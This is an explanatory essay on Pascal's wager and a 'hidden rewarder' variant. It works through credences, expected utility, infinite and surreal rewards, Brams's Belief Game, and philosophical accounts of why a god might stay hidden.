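# Pascal's-wager reasoning about hidden agents that reward belief without evidence

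## The argument and the concepts it uses

Pascal's wager, named after the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, is an argument for believing in God based on what a person could gain from belief rather than on evidence that God exists. The same reasoning applies to any powerful being that might reward people for believing in it, including one that hides. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

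Suppose a friend tells you about a "hidden rewarder", a powerful agent that leaves no trace of itself and will one day give an immense reward to everyone who believed in it without evidence. It will neither reward nor punish anyone else. Your friend admits that nobody could have proof of this. Believing the story would have small downsides, perhaps some lost time, some embarrassment and a slightly less accurate picture of the world. Should you believe it even though you think it is almost certainly false?

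### Five premises

The case for answering yes needs five premises.

1. There is some positive probability that a hidden rewarder exists.
2. Its silence is no evidence against it, because an agent that hides would be silent.
3. No rival agent offsets the reward, for instance by paying just as much to people who refuse to believe without evidence.
4. A person can believe, or at least act as a believer, for the sake of a reward, and may do so.
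5. A person should choose the act with the greatest expected utility, however large the stakes and however small the probability.

The conclusion is that you should believe in the hidden rewarder, or do what you can to become a believer.

Philosophers usually state Pascal's own argument more compactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives it three premises: a table of payoffs, a positive probability that God exists, and the rule of maximising expected utility. Premises 1 and 5 above correspond to the last two. Premises 3 and 4 state two assumptions behind a simple table of payoffs, that nobody else is handing out rewards and that a person can choose to believe. Premise 2 is included because the agent in this version of the argument is hidden.

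Premise 4 covers two different acts. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Hájek and Jackson distinguish a "doxastic wager", which is actually believing in God, from an "acceptance wager", which is acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. The difference could determine whether a hidden agent gives any reward, because an agent that rewards only sincere belief, and can tell who has it, would give nothing to someone who merely acts as if they believe.

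### Credence and evidence

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should add up to 1. Someone who gives the hidden rewarder's existence a credence of one in a million should therefore give its absence a credence of 999,999 in a million.

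A person's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality figures to illustrate how evidence changes a credence. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the prior that a randomly chosen one of them died is about 0.009. Of the roughly 16.6 million who were at least 75 years old, 1.36 million died, so learning that the person was in this group raises the credence to a posterior of about 0.082.

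How far evidence should move a credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or over, compared with between 5% and 6% of those who survived the year, so being 75 or over has a likelihood ratio of about ten as evidence that someone died that year. To update, you multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. For very small credences, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so you can multiply the credence directly with very little error.

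A ratio above 1 raises the credence and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the credence unchanged, because the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Your friend's story may be evidence of this kind. If your friend has no access to the agent and would have told the same story whether or not the agent existed, hearing it brings a possibility to your attention but gives you no reason to raise your credence.

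Premise 1 requires only that your credence be above zero. The usual defence is regularity, the principle that you may assign a credence of 0 only to impossible things. As Hájek and Jackson point out, regularity is controversial. Under the standard mathematics of probability, the chance that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is 0, although it might do so. They also discuss rejecting the premise by assigning no probability at all. A person with no evidence either way might do this, and then there is nothing to multiply the reward by.

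### Expected utility and the basic sum

A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. In Hájek and Jackson's example, a bet on a fair coin pays you $10 for heads and costs you $1 for tails, and you care only about the money and value each dollar equally. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the rule favours the bet.

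We can apply the rule to the hidden rewarder with illustrative numbers. Believing lowers your utility by 1 unit whether or not the agent exists. The reward is 10⁹ units, and your credence that the agent exists is 10⁻⁶. The expected reward is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 units, compared with the 1 unit you lose by believing.

| | Hidden rewarder exists (10⁻⁶) | No hidden rewarder (1 − 10⁻⁶) | Expected utility |
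|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | 10⁹ − 1 | −1 | 999 |
| Withhold belief | 0 | 0 | 0 |

You would almost certainly lose your unit, but by the expected utility rule you should still believe. Your credence could fall a thousandfold, to one in a billion, before the expected reward shrank to the cost. At a still lower credence, this reward would be too small to justify belief under the rule, but a larger one could be enough. At one chance in a trillion, for example, a reward of 10¹⁵ units brings the expected reward back to 1,000 units.

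Pascal made the reward infinite, which would make the size of the credence irrelevant as long as it was positive. Infinite utilities cause mathematical problems, but the argument doesn't need them. Hájek and Jackson observe that the wager only has to persuade its actual audience, which is finite. Someone in that audience has the lowest positive credence. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person would also persuade everyone else with a positive credence, and ordinary decision theory can handle a finite reward.

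The rule in premise 5 comes from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means that suit one's ends. The same entry lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory, and the hidden rewarder is a case of this kind.

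The units of utility also matter. Decision theorists commonly construct utilities from a person's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their utility scale.

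If the units in the basic sum come from preferences of this sort, then calling the reward "a billion units" means that you value a one-in-a-billion chance of it exactly as much as 1 unit for sure. No prize is worth a billion units to someone who would always refuse to trade a sure unit for a one-in-a-billion chance of it, and that person could accept the expected utility rule without being moved by the hidden rewarder. Premise 5 is much more contentious if the units measure something in the world, such as days of happy life. It then implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion happy days is worth as much as one happy day for certain, which many people doubt.

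### Why dominance is not enough

You can sometimes choose more simply, without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The encyclopedia's entry on Pascal gives the case of a magician who is about to toss a coin that you know nothing about. A correct bet wins $1, and someone who likes bets on heads will give you $1 for making one, whether or not you win. Betting on heads gets you $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Betting on tails gets you nothing if it lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Betting on heads therefore dominates, however the coin is weighted.

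If believing in the hidden rewarder were free, belief would dominate in the same way. Believers would gain a billion units if the agent existed and lose nothing if it didn't. The cost of 1 unit spoils this, since a believer in a world without the agent ends up slightly worse off than someone who withheld belief. However small the cost is, it forces the argument to rely on a probability and a rule for weighing it. (Even with free belief, a person whose credence was 0 would have no reason to prefer believing, because the only state in which it pays would be one they had ruled out.)

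### Agents that go unobserved, agents that hide, and agents that pay for belief without evidence

Much of the argument's apparent strength comes from sliding between three different ideas of the agent.

The least demanding case is an agent that nobody has observed, though it isn't trying to conceal itself and might have turned up. The lack of observations is evidence against such an agent. For example, the agent might pay believers a billion units, and your credence in it might start at one in a million. If it existed, a thorough search would find it nine times out of ten. A failed search therefore has a probability of 0.1 if the agent exists and 1 if it doesn't. This likelihood ratio of 0.1 lowers your credence to about one in ten million. The expected reward is still 100 units, so one failed search does not defeat the argument. After three independent failed searches, the expected reward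 is about equal to the cost, and after a fourth it is well below the cost.

If the agent hides perfectly, a search has a probability of 1 of failing whether or not the agent exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the credence stays at one in a million however many searches fail. Premise 2 is only the claim that hiding prevents failed searches from lowering the credence.

However, an agent's hiding does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe in it. A hidden agent that doesn't care what people think of it rewards believers and doubters equally, so their payoffs differ only by the one unit that believers give up. The argument needs a hidden agent whose reward depends on belief without evidence. Under that condition, the billion units appear only in the believer's row of the table.

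Because the agent rewards only belief without evidence, anyone who waits for proof before believing loses the reward. If it rewarded belief of any kind, a cautious person could wait until the agent showed itself, if it ever did, and believe then at no risk. This condition could also explain why the agent hides, since an agent that wants people to believe without evidence has a reason not to provide any.

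Each of these additions can lower the probability of the claim but never raise it, so your credence in an agent that hides and rewards belief without evidence cannot exceed your credence in an unobserved agent of any kind. Suppose you gave one chance in a thousand to there being some powerful agent that nobody has observed, and thought that one in a hundred such agents would hide perfectly and that one in ten of those would reward belief without evidence. Multiplying these gives one in a million, the figure in the basic sum. Using one in a thousand instead would be a mistake, because it leaves out the probabilities of the hiding and the reward. The other nine tenths of the hiding agents also matter, because some of them might reward people for withholding belief, which premise 3 rules out.

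## Pascal's wager, premise by premise

Pascal died in 1662, before finishing a book defending Christianity. Editors published his notes for it in 1670 as the *Pensées* ("thoughts"), and the wager comes from a note headed "Infinite—nothing". The philosopher Ian Hacking described the manuscript as two pieces of paper with handwriting "going in all directions", which helps explain why scholars disagree about how to read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds four arguments in the note, and the third is what philosophers usually mean by Pascal's wager.

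### Four arguments for wagering

Pascal starts, in *Pensées*, from the premise that God either exists or doesn't and that reason cannot settle which. An imagined critic answers that the sensible course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies, "you must wager. It is not optional." Someone who never decides still lives without religion and misses any reward for it. Likewise, the undecided get nothing from a hidden agent that rewards only believers.

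The first argument needs no probabilities. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." The encyclopedia's payoffs amount to this:

| | There is a God | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | You gain everything | Nothing changes |
| Bet against God | You end in misery | Nothing changes |

The worst result of wagering for God is that nothing changes, which is also the best result of wagering against God. The encyclopedia calls this superdominance, which, unlike ordinary dominance, compares the worst outcome of one act with the best outcome of the other. Wagering for God would therefore be at least as good as wagering against, even if your choice affected whether God existed.

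Pascal's critic objects that he "may perhaps wager too much." A believer gives up some worldly pleasures and, if there is no God, also holds a false belief. Pascal lists "the true" among the things a person can lose. Any such loss makes the two entries in the right-hand column unequal. The argument then fails for the same reason that dominance failed once belief in the hidden rewarder reduced the payoff by 1 unit.

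The second argument takes into account what you stake, which is your one earthly life. Pascal supposes "an equal risk of gain and of loss", which the encyclopedia reads as a probability of one half for each. A prize of two lives then has an expected value of ½ × 2 = 1 life, which equals the stake, so you may play. A prize of three lives has an expected value of 1.5, so you would be unwise to refuse. The actual prize is an eternity of happiness, which is far better than three lives.

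Hacking called the assignment of a probability of one half to God's existence "a monstrous premiss". Being unable to tell whether God exists is not obviously a reason to think the two possibilities equally likely, and many people in Pascal's audience would not have thought so.

Pascal's third argument drops the assumption that God's existence has a probability of one half. It requires only "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". In the modern version, *p* is your credence that God exists, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite numbers.

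| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The expected utilities are:

- Wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃) = a finite number

Infinity times any positive number is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite number leaves it infinite. Wagering for God therefore has infinite expected utility whether your credence is one half or one in a trillion. Some readers give damnation a value of minus infinity, which would make wagering against God look even worse. Hájek and Jackson think this reading is hard to reconcile with the text, since Pascal calls God's justice to the outcast "less vast" than his mercy to the elect.

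Pascal also considers the objection that what we stake is certain while the reward is not. He answers that every gambler risks something certain for something uncertain, and can do so reasonably. How much to stake depends on the size of the prize and the odds of winning. The encyclopedia shows that this amounts to the modern rule of expected utility.

The fourth argument comes at the end of the note, where Pascal claims that believers "gain in this life" too. He says they will be honest, humble, grateful and generous, and will not miss the pleasures they give up. If so, even the worst result of wagering for God is strictly better than the best result of wagering against. Wagering for God would then be the better choice even for someone certain that God does not exist. The argument depends on whether religious life is better, which is partly a question of fact and partly a question of what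 a person values. The hidden rewarder's story, by contrast, describes no way of life that might benefit believers, and it assumes that belief has a small downside.

Others made similar arguments before Pascal. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, quotes the Christian writer Arnobius, who argued around the year 300 that when two things are uncertain, it is more rational to believe the one that offers hope. The believer comes to no harm if the promise is false, but the unbeliever loses salvation if it is true. In 1637 the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond weighed "a pinprick for a quarter of an hour" against endless torment.

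In 1638, the English theologian William Chillingworth asked who would refuse to spend a penny on "any little hope" of gaining a hundred thousand pounds. There were 240 pence to the pound, so the prize was 24 million times the stake. If every penny has the same value to you, the expected utility rule favours the bet at any chance better than one in 24 million. Chillingworth then spoke of infinite happiness, but as Franklin notes, this kind of reasoning also works with a large finite payoff.

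### The God who hides

Pascal's God is a hidden agent. In fragment 194 of the *Pensées*, which Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2* reprints, Pascal answers people who attack Christianity because they see no clear sign of God. Their complaint would count against a religion that claimed to have "a clear view of God", but Christianity teaches that God "has hidden Himself from their knowledge", so a Christian should expect to see no clear sign of him. Pascal held that a true religion must say that God is hidden, because a religion that promised an open view of God would conflict with everyday experience.

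However, Pascal's God hides only from some people. Anderson and Collette (2018), in *Wagering With and Without Pascal*, quote a fragment in which God gives "signs of himself that are visible to those who seek him" and stays hidden from those who flee. Pascal describes looking for "some sign" of God in a silent universe, and he calls the biblical prophecies "the strongest proof of Jesus Christ". When the critic in the wager asks if there is any way to see the faces of the cards, Pascal answers yes, "Scripture and the rest".

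Pascal also argues in fragment 559 (A Puritan's Mind, *Section 8*) that if God had never appeared, people could not tell whether there was no God or whether they were merely unworthy to know him. God's appearances, he writes, "remove the ambiguity". The hidden rewarder has never appeared to anyone, so by Pascal's reasoning its absence is ambiguous.

Scholars disagree about how much the wager relies on this evidence. On the philosopher Daniel Garber's reading, the wager persuades people to take up religious practice, and they can appreciate the evidence only afterwards. Anderson and Collette think the proofs come first in the order of reasons. Pascal's statement that reason "can decide nothing here" would then mean only that nobody can strictly demonstrate God's existence, which leaves room for weaker evidence. They conclude that the wager works as an additional reason for people who already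 have ordinary reasons to believe, and that it fails without convincing proofs. They also admit that the evidence from prophecy is rather weak. If they are right about Pascal, the hidden-rewarder argument uses his reasoning about payoffs without the support he thought it needed.

### The five premises compared

Pascal's argument and the hidden-rewarder argument both need the five premises, but they support them differently.

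| Premise | Pascal's God | Hidden rewarder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive probability | Pascal assumes some chance and offers evidence from scripture | Nobody has any evidence to offer |
| 2. Silence is no evidence against it | God hides from people who do not seek him, but seekers should find signs | The agent leaves no signs for anyone |
| 3. No rival offsets the reward | Pascal considers only one God, and elsewhere cites prophecy against other religions | No evidence favours this agent over a rival |
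| 4. Belief for a reward | Pascal advises unbelievers to adopt religious habits | Believers must also lack evidence for their belief |
| 5. Maximise expected utility | The reward is infinite | A large finite reward is enough |

Critics have attacked premise 3 since the eighteenth century with the many-gods objection, that other possible gods might reward other conduct.

The most important difference is that the hidden rewarder rewards only belief held without evidence. If a fulfilled prophecy raised your credence in Pascal's God from one in a million to one half, you would have more reason to believe, and the reward for believing would be as large as before. But if you found evidence that raised your credence in the hidden rewarder by the same amount, you would get nothing for believing because of it.

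A defender of the hidden rewarder therefore cannot offer evidence for premise 1, or evidence that this agent is more probable than its rivals, without destroying the audience's chance of a reward. Pascal could at least try to offer both kinds of evidence for God.

### What an infinite reward breaks

Ordinary decision theory can handle the hidden rewarder's billion units, but not Pascal's infinite reward. One problem is that infinite utility violates continuity, as Hájek and Jackson show. Continuity, which the holiday example relied on, requires some lottery between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose you can have either a sure $1 or a gamble between salvation and nothing. You will prefer the gamble if it gives you any chance of salvation and the dollar if it gives you none, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the dollar.

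Infinite utility also hides differences that should matter. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) describes two coin tosses that both give you infinite utility on heads. On tails, you gain 10,000 units in the first and lose 10,000 in the second. The first is clearly the better bet, but both have infinite expected utility, so maximizing expected utility gives you no reason to prefer it.

The philosophers Antony Duff, in 1986, and Alan Hájek, in 2003, used this feature of infinity to argue that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Suppose that you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. This is a mixed strategy, meaning that you let chance choose between your options. Its expected utility is:

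(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞

The coin toss has the same infinite expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does a plan to wager for God only if your ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. Almost anything you do leaves some chance that you will end up wagering for God. You might go out for a hamburger and be converted next year. If that chance is positive, eating the hamburger also has infinite expected utility. So does trying hard to avoid belief, because the attempt might fail. Every act then has the same expected utility, so maximising expected utility gives no reason to choose wagering for God over anything else.

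In 2011 the philosopher Bradley Monton replied that someone who tosses the coin and gets tails is back where they started. If tossing was rational the first time, it is rational again. Anyone who keeps tossing will eventually get heads, with probability 1, and from then on will wager for God.

Robertson answered in 2012 that some series of gambles need not end this way. Suppose you roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on through the square numbers, and you wager for God only if a roll comes up 1. The chance that you have still not wagered is 3/4 after the first roll, 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 after the second, and 2/3 × 15/16 = 5/8 after the third. After *n* rolls it is (*n* + 2) / (2(*n* + 1)), which approaches one half but never reaches it. Even if you rolled forever, you would have only an even chance of wagering for God.

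Easwaran and Monton then proved that the probability does reach 1 if there are uncountably many rolls, roughly one for every instant in a stretch of time. They accept that nobody could roll that many times, but argue that you should act now as an idealised version of yourself would eventually act. This adds a principle of rationality to the expected utility rule, which still gives the first coin toss the same score as wagering for God outright.

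Rejecting Pascal's premises doesn't entirely remove the problem. Hájek points out that you might think they are almost certainly false but still give a credence of one in a billion to their all being true. If they are true, every act has infinite expected utility. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so every act also has infinite expected utility for you, even one that has nothing to do with religion, such as insuring your house. If you also give some credence to an infinite punishment, the calculation contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so you can't compare your options. The encyclopedia calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

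### Finite and surreal rewards

The simplest repair is to make the reward large but finite. In the basic sum, believing in the hidden rewarder had an expected utility of 999. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to believe has an expected utility of 499.5, and believing only if you win a million-ticket lottery has about 0.001, so believing outright is now the best option. Anderson and Collette make the same point with an afterlife of 10,000 good years. A coin toss is worth half as much as belief, and still is if the afterlife lasts 10,001 years or 10,002. They doubt that making the afterlife endless could make it reasonable to accept a lower chance of getting there.

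A finite reward justifies belief only for people whose credence is high enough, and it can't represent everyone's preferences. In an example from Chen and Rubio, a woman named Theresa has a credence of 0.6 that Odin is the true god and 0.4 that Ra is. Both offer equally good afterlives. Every extra dollar is worth the same to her, yet no amount of money could persuade her to switch from Odin to Ra. If the afterlife had a finite value *n*, switching would lower her expected utility by 0.2*n*, and a large enough payment would make up for it, so her preferences make sense only if salvation is infinitely better than money.

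Other philosophers keep the infinite reward but change the arithmetic. Jackson and Rogers (2019), whose work Hájek and Jackson summarise, compare a 0.9 chance of an infinite good with a 0.1 chance of it. You should clearly prefer the 0.9 chance, although the usual arithmetic makes the two equal. If a higher chance of an infinite good is worth more, wagering for God outright is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to.

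Hájek worries that this departs from Pascal's theology. Pascal wrote that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and he seems to have thought that nothing could improve on salvation. It is hard to find a quantity that gets smaller when halved but no larger when 1 is added. Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best possible thing, since they find it less plausible than the preference for a 0.9 chance of salvation. Nothing in the hidden-rewarder story implies that its reward is the best possible, so that version has no such claim to give up.

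Chen and Rubio supply arithmetic of this kind using the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway developed. They include all the ordinary numbers and infinite numbers such as ω (omega), which is larger than every ordinary number. They also include infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which are above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The familiar rules of arithmetic still apply, so ½ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is 0. A 50% chance of ω is therefore worse than ω for certain, and the mixed-strategies objection fails.

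With surreal utilities, the best choice depends on your credences. Chen and Rubio imagine someone who takes three gods seriously. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. An ordinary life without any god is worth 100. These are the payoffs for the two options that matter most:

| | Zeus | Athena | Apollo | No god |
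|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

Suppose this person's credences are 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god. Following Zeus then has an expected utility of 0.7ω + 10, compared with −0.1ω + 10 for atheism. If the credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, following Zeus has an expected utility of 0.1ω + 50, compared with 0.3ω + 50 for atheism, so atheism is better.

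Surreal numbers also come in different sizes of infinity. If Apollo's reward belongs to a much higher order of infinity than anything Zeus offers, atheism wins even with the first set of credences, unless the credence in Apollo is infinitesimal. Chen and Rubio conclude that Pascal's wager depends on the evidence more than it seemed to, because evidence should determine how much credence each god gets.

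### Refusing premise 1

All these calculations assume a positive credence that the agent exists. Someone can resist the wager by setting that credence to 0, because decision theorists normally treat 0 × ∞ as 0, which leaves only the finite payoffs without God to compare. An atheist might defend this credence by arguing that the idea of God is contradictory. Hájek and Jackson reply that certainty may be unwarranted even where the truth is a matter of necessity. Their example is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody should be certain which.

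The idea of a hidden rewarder isn't obviously contradictory, so a credence of 0 needs some other defence. Franklin offers a practical one. Engineers assessing a nuclear power plant plan for risks they have some evidence of and ignore disasters somebody has merely imagined. He thinks gods invented for a philosophical argument should be ignored too, whereas Catholicism was a serious possibility for Pascal's readers in the Paris of 1660. This standard would rule out the hidden-rewarder argument without dismissing Pascal's wager at the outset.

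Franklin adds that an invented hypothesis could gain a positive probability if someone found a half-way reasonable argument for it. This is hard to reconcile with a literal credence of 0, which no amount of ordinary evidence could raise, because prior odds of 0 stay at 0 whatever the likelihood ratio. His advice makes more sense as a rule for leaving a hypothesis out of the decision until there is some reason to include it.

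An infinitesimal credence is another possibility. Chen and Rubio describe a man who at first won't sell his ticket to salvation at any price. After seeing a great deal of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it but still wouldn't give it away. If he values salvation infinitely, his credence in the ticket must now be infinitesimal. Similarly, if the hidden rewarder offered ω units, your credence in it was 1/ω, and believing meant giving up 1 unit, the expected reward would equal what you gave up. Pascal excluded such cases by requiring a finite number of chances of loss.

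A person's credence may also be imprecise, covering a range of values. For instance, few people could give an exact probability that their neighbour has a can of tuna. Hájek argues that Pascal's wager fails if the range for God's existence may include 0. The philosopher Susanna Rinard replies that if God's existence is neither necessary nor impossible, regularity excludes 0 from the range.

Her reply is less useful for the hidden rewarder, because its reward is finite. In the basic calculation, believing breaks even at a credence of one in a billion. If your credence ranges from one in a trillion to one in a million, the expected utility of believing ranges from about −1 to 999, which includes 0, the expected utility of withholding belief. Even though every credence in that range is above 0, the expected utility rule can't determine whether to believe without a further principle for choosing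 under imprecise credences.

Finally, you might have no credence at all. Pascal's talk of an "infinite chaos" between us and God gives this response some support, since even a credence of one half might imply evidence that nobody has. The third argument doesn't work without a credence. Pascal could still use his fourth argument, which needs no probabilities if religious life is better than the alternative. A defender of the hidden rewarder can't do this, because believers give something up in this life and get nothing back unless the agent exists.

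## Why a powerful agent might hide and still want belief

A powerful agent that wants people to believe in it could simply appear. The hidden agent in these wagers never does, and its existence would be more plausible if a sensible goal explained why. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help identify goals that would make hiding the agent's best choice.

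### The Belief Game

In *Belief in God*, the political scientist Steven Brams (1982) described a "Belief Game" between God and a human. God chooses whether to reveal himself, and the human chooses whether to believe in him, each without knowing the other's choice. Brams has an agnostic in mind, so "not believing" means suspending judgement rather than concluding that there is no God.

Each player has a main goal and a lesser goal that settles ties. God mainly wants the human to believe, and secondarily prefers not to reveal himself. The human mainly wants the evidence to support their belief or non-belief, and secondarily prefers to believe. These goals determine how each player ranks the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). God's rank comes first in each pair.

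| | Human believes | Human does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| God reveals himself | (3, 4) | (1, 1) |
| God does not reveal himself | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

The bottom-left outcome is belief without evidence, which is what the hidden rewarder pays for. God likes it best. The human ranks it third, because nothing bears out the belief. (The numbers are only ranks. An outcome ranked 4 is better than one ranked 3, but the gap could be tiny or enormous, so you can't multiply the ranks by probabilities.)

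Hiding is God's dominant strategy because it gives him a better outcome whether or not the human believes. God gets his best outcome instead of his second best if the human believes, and his third best instead of his worst if the human doesn't.

The human has no dominant strategy, because believing is better if God reveals himself and not believing is better if he doesn't. But Brams assumes that the players know each other's rankings, so the human can work out that God will hide. The human's best response is then not to believe, which leads to (2, 3). These choices are the game's only Nash equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on by switching alone.

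Both players would prefer (3, 4), where God reveals himself and the human believes. That outcome isn't stable, because God does better by hiding once the human believes, and the human then does better by giving up the belief. Brams compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects both confess though both would do better if neither did. In that game each player has a dominant strategy, whereas here only God does.

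### Changing who moves first and who can predict whom

Suppose God moves first and the human sees his move. If God hides, the human won't believe, and God gets his third-best outcome. If God reveals himself, the human will believe, and God gets his second-best outcome. God therefore reveals himself, which solves the problem. Brams doubts that this applies to agnostics, since they aren't sure anyone exists to make the first move.

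Omniscience doesn't change the outcome. Hiding is God's best choice whether or not the human believes, so he gains nothing by predicting what the human will do. The human knows that God will hide either way, and so still doesn't believe.

If the human could instead predict God's choice, and God knew this, God would reveal himself. The human would be responding to what God was actually going to do, just as if God had moved first. Brams finds an omniscient human no more credible than a God who visibly moves first. He also points out that the problem would disappear if God preferred revealing himself to staying hidden, because revelation and belief would then be the best outcome for both players.

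*The revelation game* (Brams, 2011) uses the same table but replaces God with a "superior being" and lets the players take turns changing their choices. Play stops if it returns to where it began. Suppose the being starts out hidden and the human starts out not believing. If the being reveals itself, the human will start to believe. The being would then prefer to hide again, but it can foresee that the human would stop believing and play would end back at the start. It does better by staying in view, so players who look ahead end with the being revealed and the human believing, an outcome they could not reach before.

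In another version, the being gets belief without evidence. If it can keep alternating between appearing and hiding for longer than the human can stand, the human will eventually settle for believing while it hides. Brams expects such belief to be unstable, because people's memories of the last revelation fade and they need another. A hidden rewarder couldn't use this method, because it has never appeared to anyone, and anyone who saw it would have evidence.

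### Putting the reward into the table

Brams invites readers who disagree with his rankings to try others. For example, we can keep God's goals and change the human's. From best to worst, the human now ranks the outcomes "believe, not revealed", "believe, revealed", "do not believe, not revealed", and "do not believe, revealed".

| | Human believes | Human does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals itself | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
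| Agent does not reveal itself | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |

Believing is now the human's dominant strategy, and hiding is still the agent's. The only equilibrium is belief without evidence, which is also the best outcome for both.

Brams's human disliked unsupported belief, but the new human likes it best because we assumed that it brings a reward. The table describes what a person would do if they already knew about the reward, so it gives us no reason to think that there is one. We could just as easily produce an equilibrium for an agent that rewards non-belief by putting non-belief at the top of both players' rankings.

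Both tables also assume that the agent exists. As Brams observes, God might fail to establish his existence because he chooses not to or because there is no God, and the human can't tell which. If we added a third row for a world with no agent, belief would no longer be dominant, and we would again have to calculate expected utility.

The Belief Game removes one objection, that no rational agent would want belief and also withhold the evidence for it, because Brams describes goals that would make this rational. In his original game, however, hiding would prevent an agent with those goals from getting the belief it wanted.

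### Proposed motives for hiding

Brams simply assumes in the game that God likes to stay hidden. In his 2011 article, he offers the reason that the being can test people's faith only by staying inscrutable.

Philosophers of religion have proposed many other reasons why God might hide, mostly in reply to J. L. Schellenberg. He argues that a perfectly loving God would ensure that everyone who is capable of a relationship with him and isn't resisting one believes that he exists. Since some of these people don't believe, Schellenberg concludes that there is no such God. His argument doesn't apply directly to the hidden rewarder, which need not be loving, but the rewarder might share some of the motives that Schellenberg's critics attribute to God.

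The philosopher Michael Murray thinks God hides to avoid coercing people. *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (Lovering, 2004) quotes his claim that God's obvious presence would give people "overpowering incentives" to do good. Many would obey out of fear of punishment or of missing a very great reward, and could not develop a moral character of their own. Murray compares this to a mugging, where you hand over your money because, with a gun at your back, you can't reasonably do anything else. *Examining Objections to the Problem of Divine Hiddenness* (Olsen, 2016) explains that Murray's God avoids this by leaving his existence "epistemically ambiguous", so that the threat is less immediate.

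Richard Swinburne argues that if God were always in view, the desire to please him and avoid punishment would overwhelm any temptation to do wrong. John Hick makes a similar argument using "epistemic distance", a gap in knowledge between people and God. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* describes this as a world that looks ambiguous and doesn't force God's existence on anyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence*, Hick thinks people need this distance to make genuine moral choices and so become virtuous.

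Schellenberg replies that firm believers do wrong all the time. His example, which Paytas recounts in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows* (2019), is the apostle Paul, who had little doubt that God existed and still found himself capable of sin. Swinburne answered that people like Paul can commit lesser sins but not mortal ones. Paytas agrees with Schellenberg that this concession badly weakens the argument, because people who can still do wrong haven't clearly lost their freedom.

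Paytas defends a different argument, which he finds in Immanuel Kant. If people knew that God rewarded goodness, they might still do wrong, but they could never regard doing right as a real sacrifice. Kant imagines a prince who threatens to hang a man unless he slanders someone innocent. The man can't be sure he would refuse, but he recognises that he could, and so discovers that he is free to act against even his strongest desire. If he knew heaven awaited those who refused, refusing would also be in his interest.

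The Kant scholar Eric Watkins objects that people might do their duty for its own sake even when it also benefits them. Paytas accepts that they could do so on particular occasions, but he thinks they need some experience of duty conflicting with self-interest, and certainty about God would deprive them of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Cullison similarly argues that people who die to save others genuinely sacrifice themselves only if they have enough doubt about God to think that death may really be the end.

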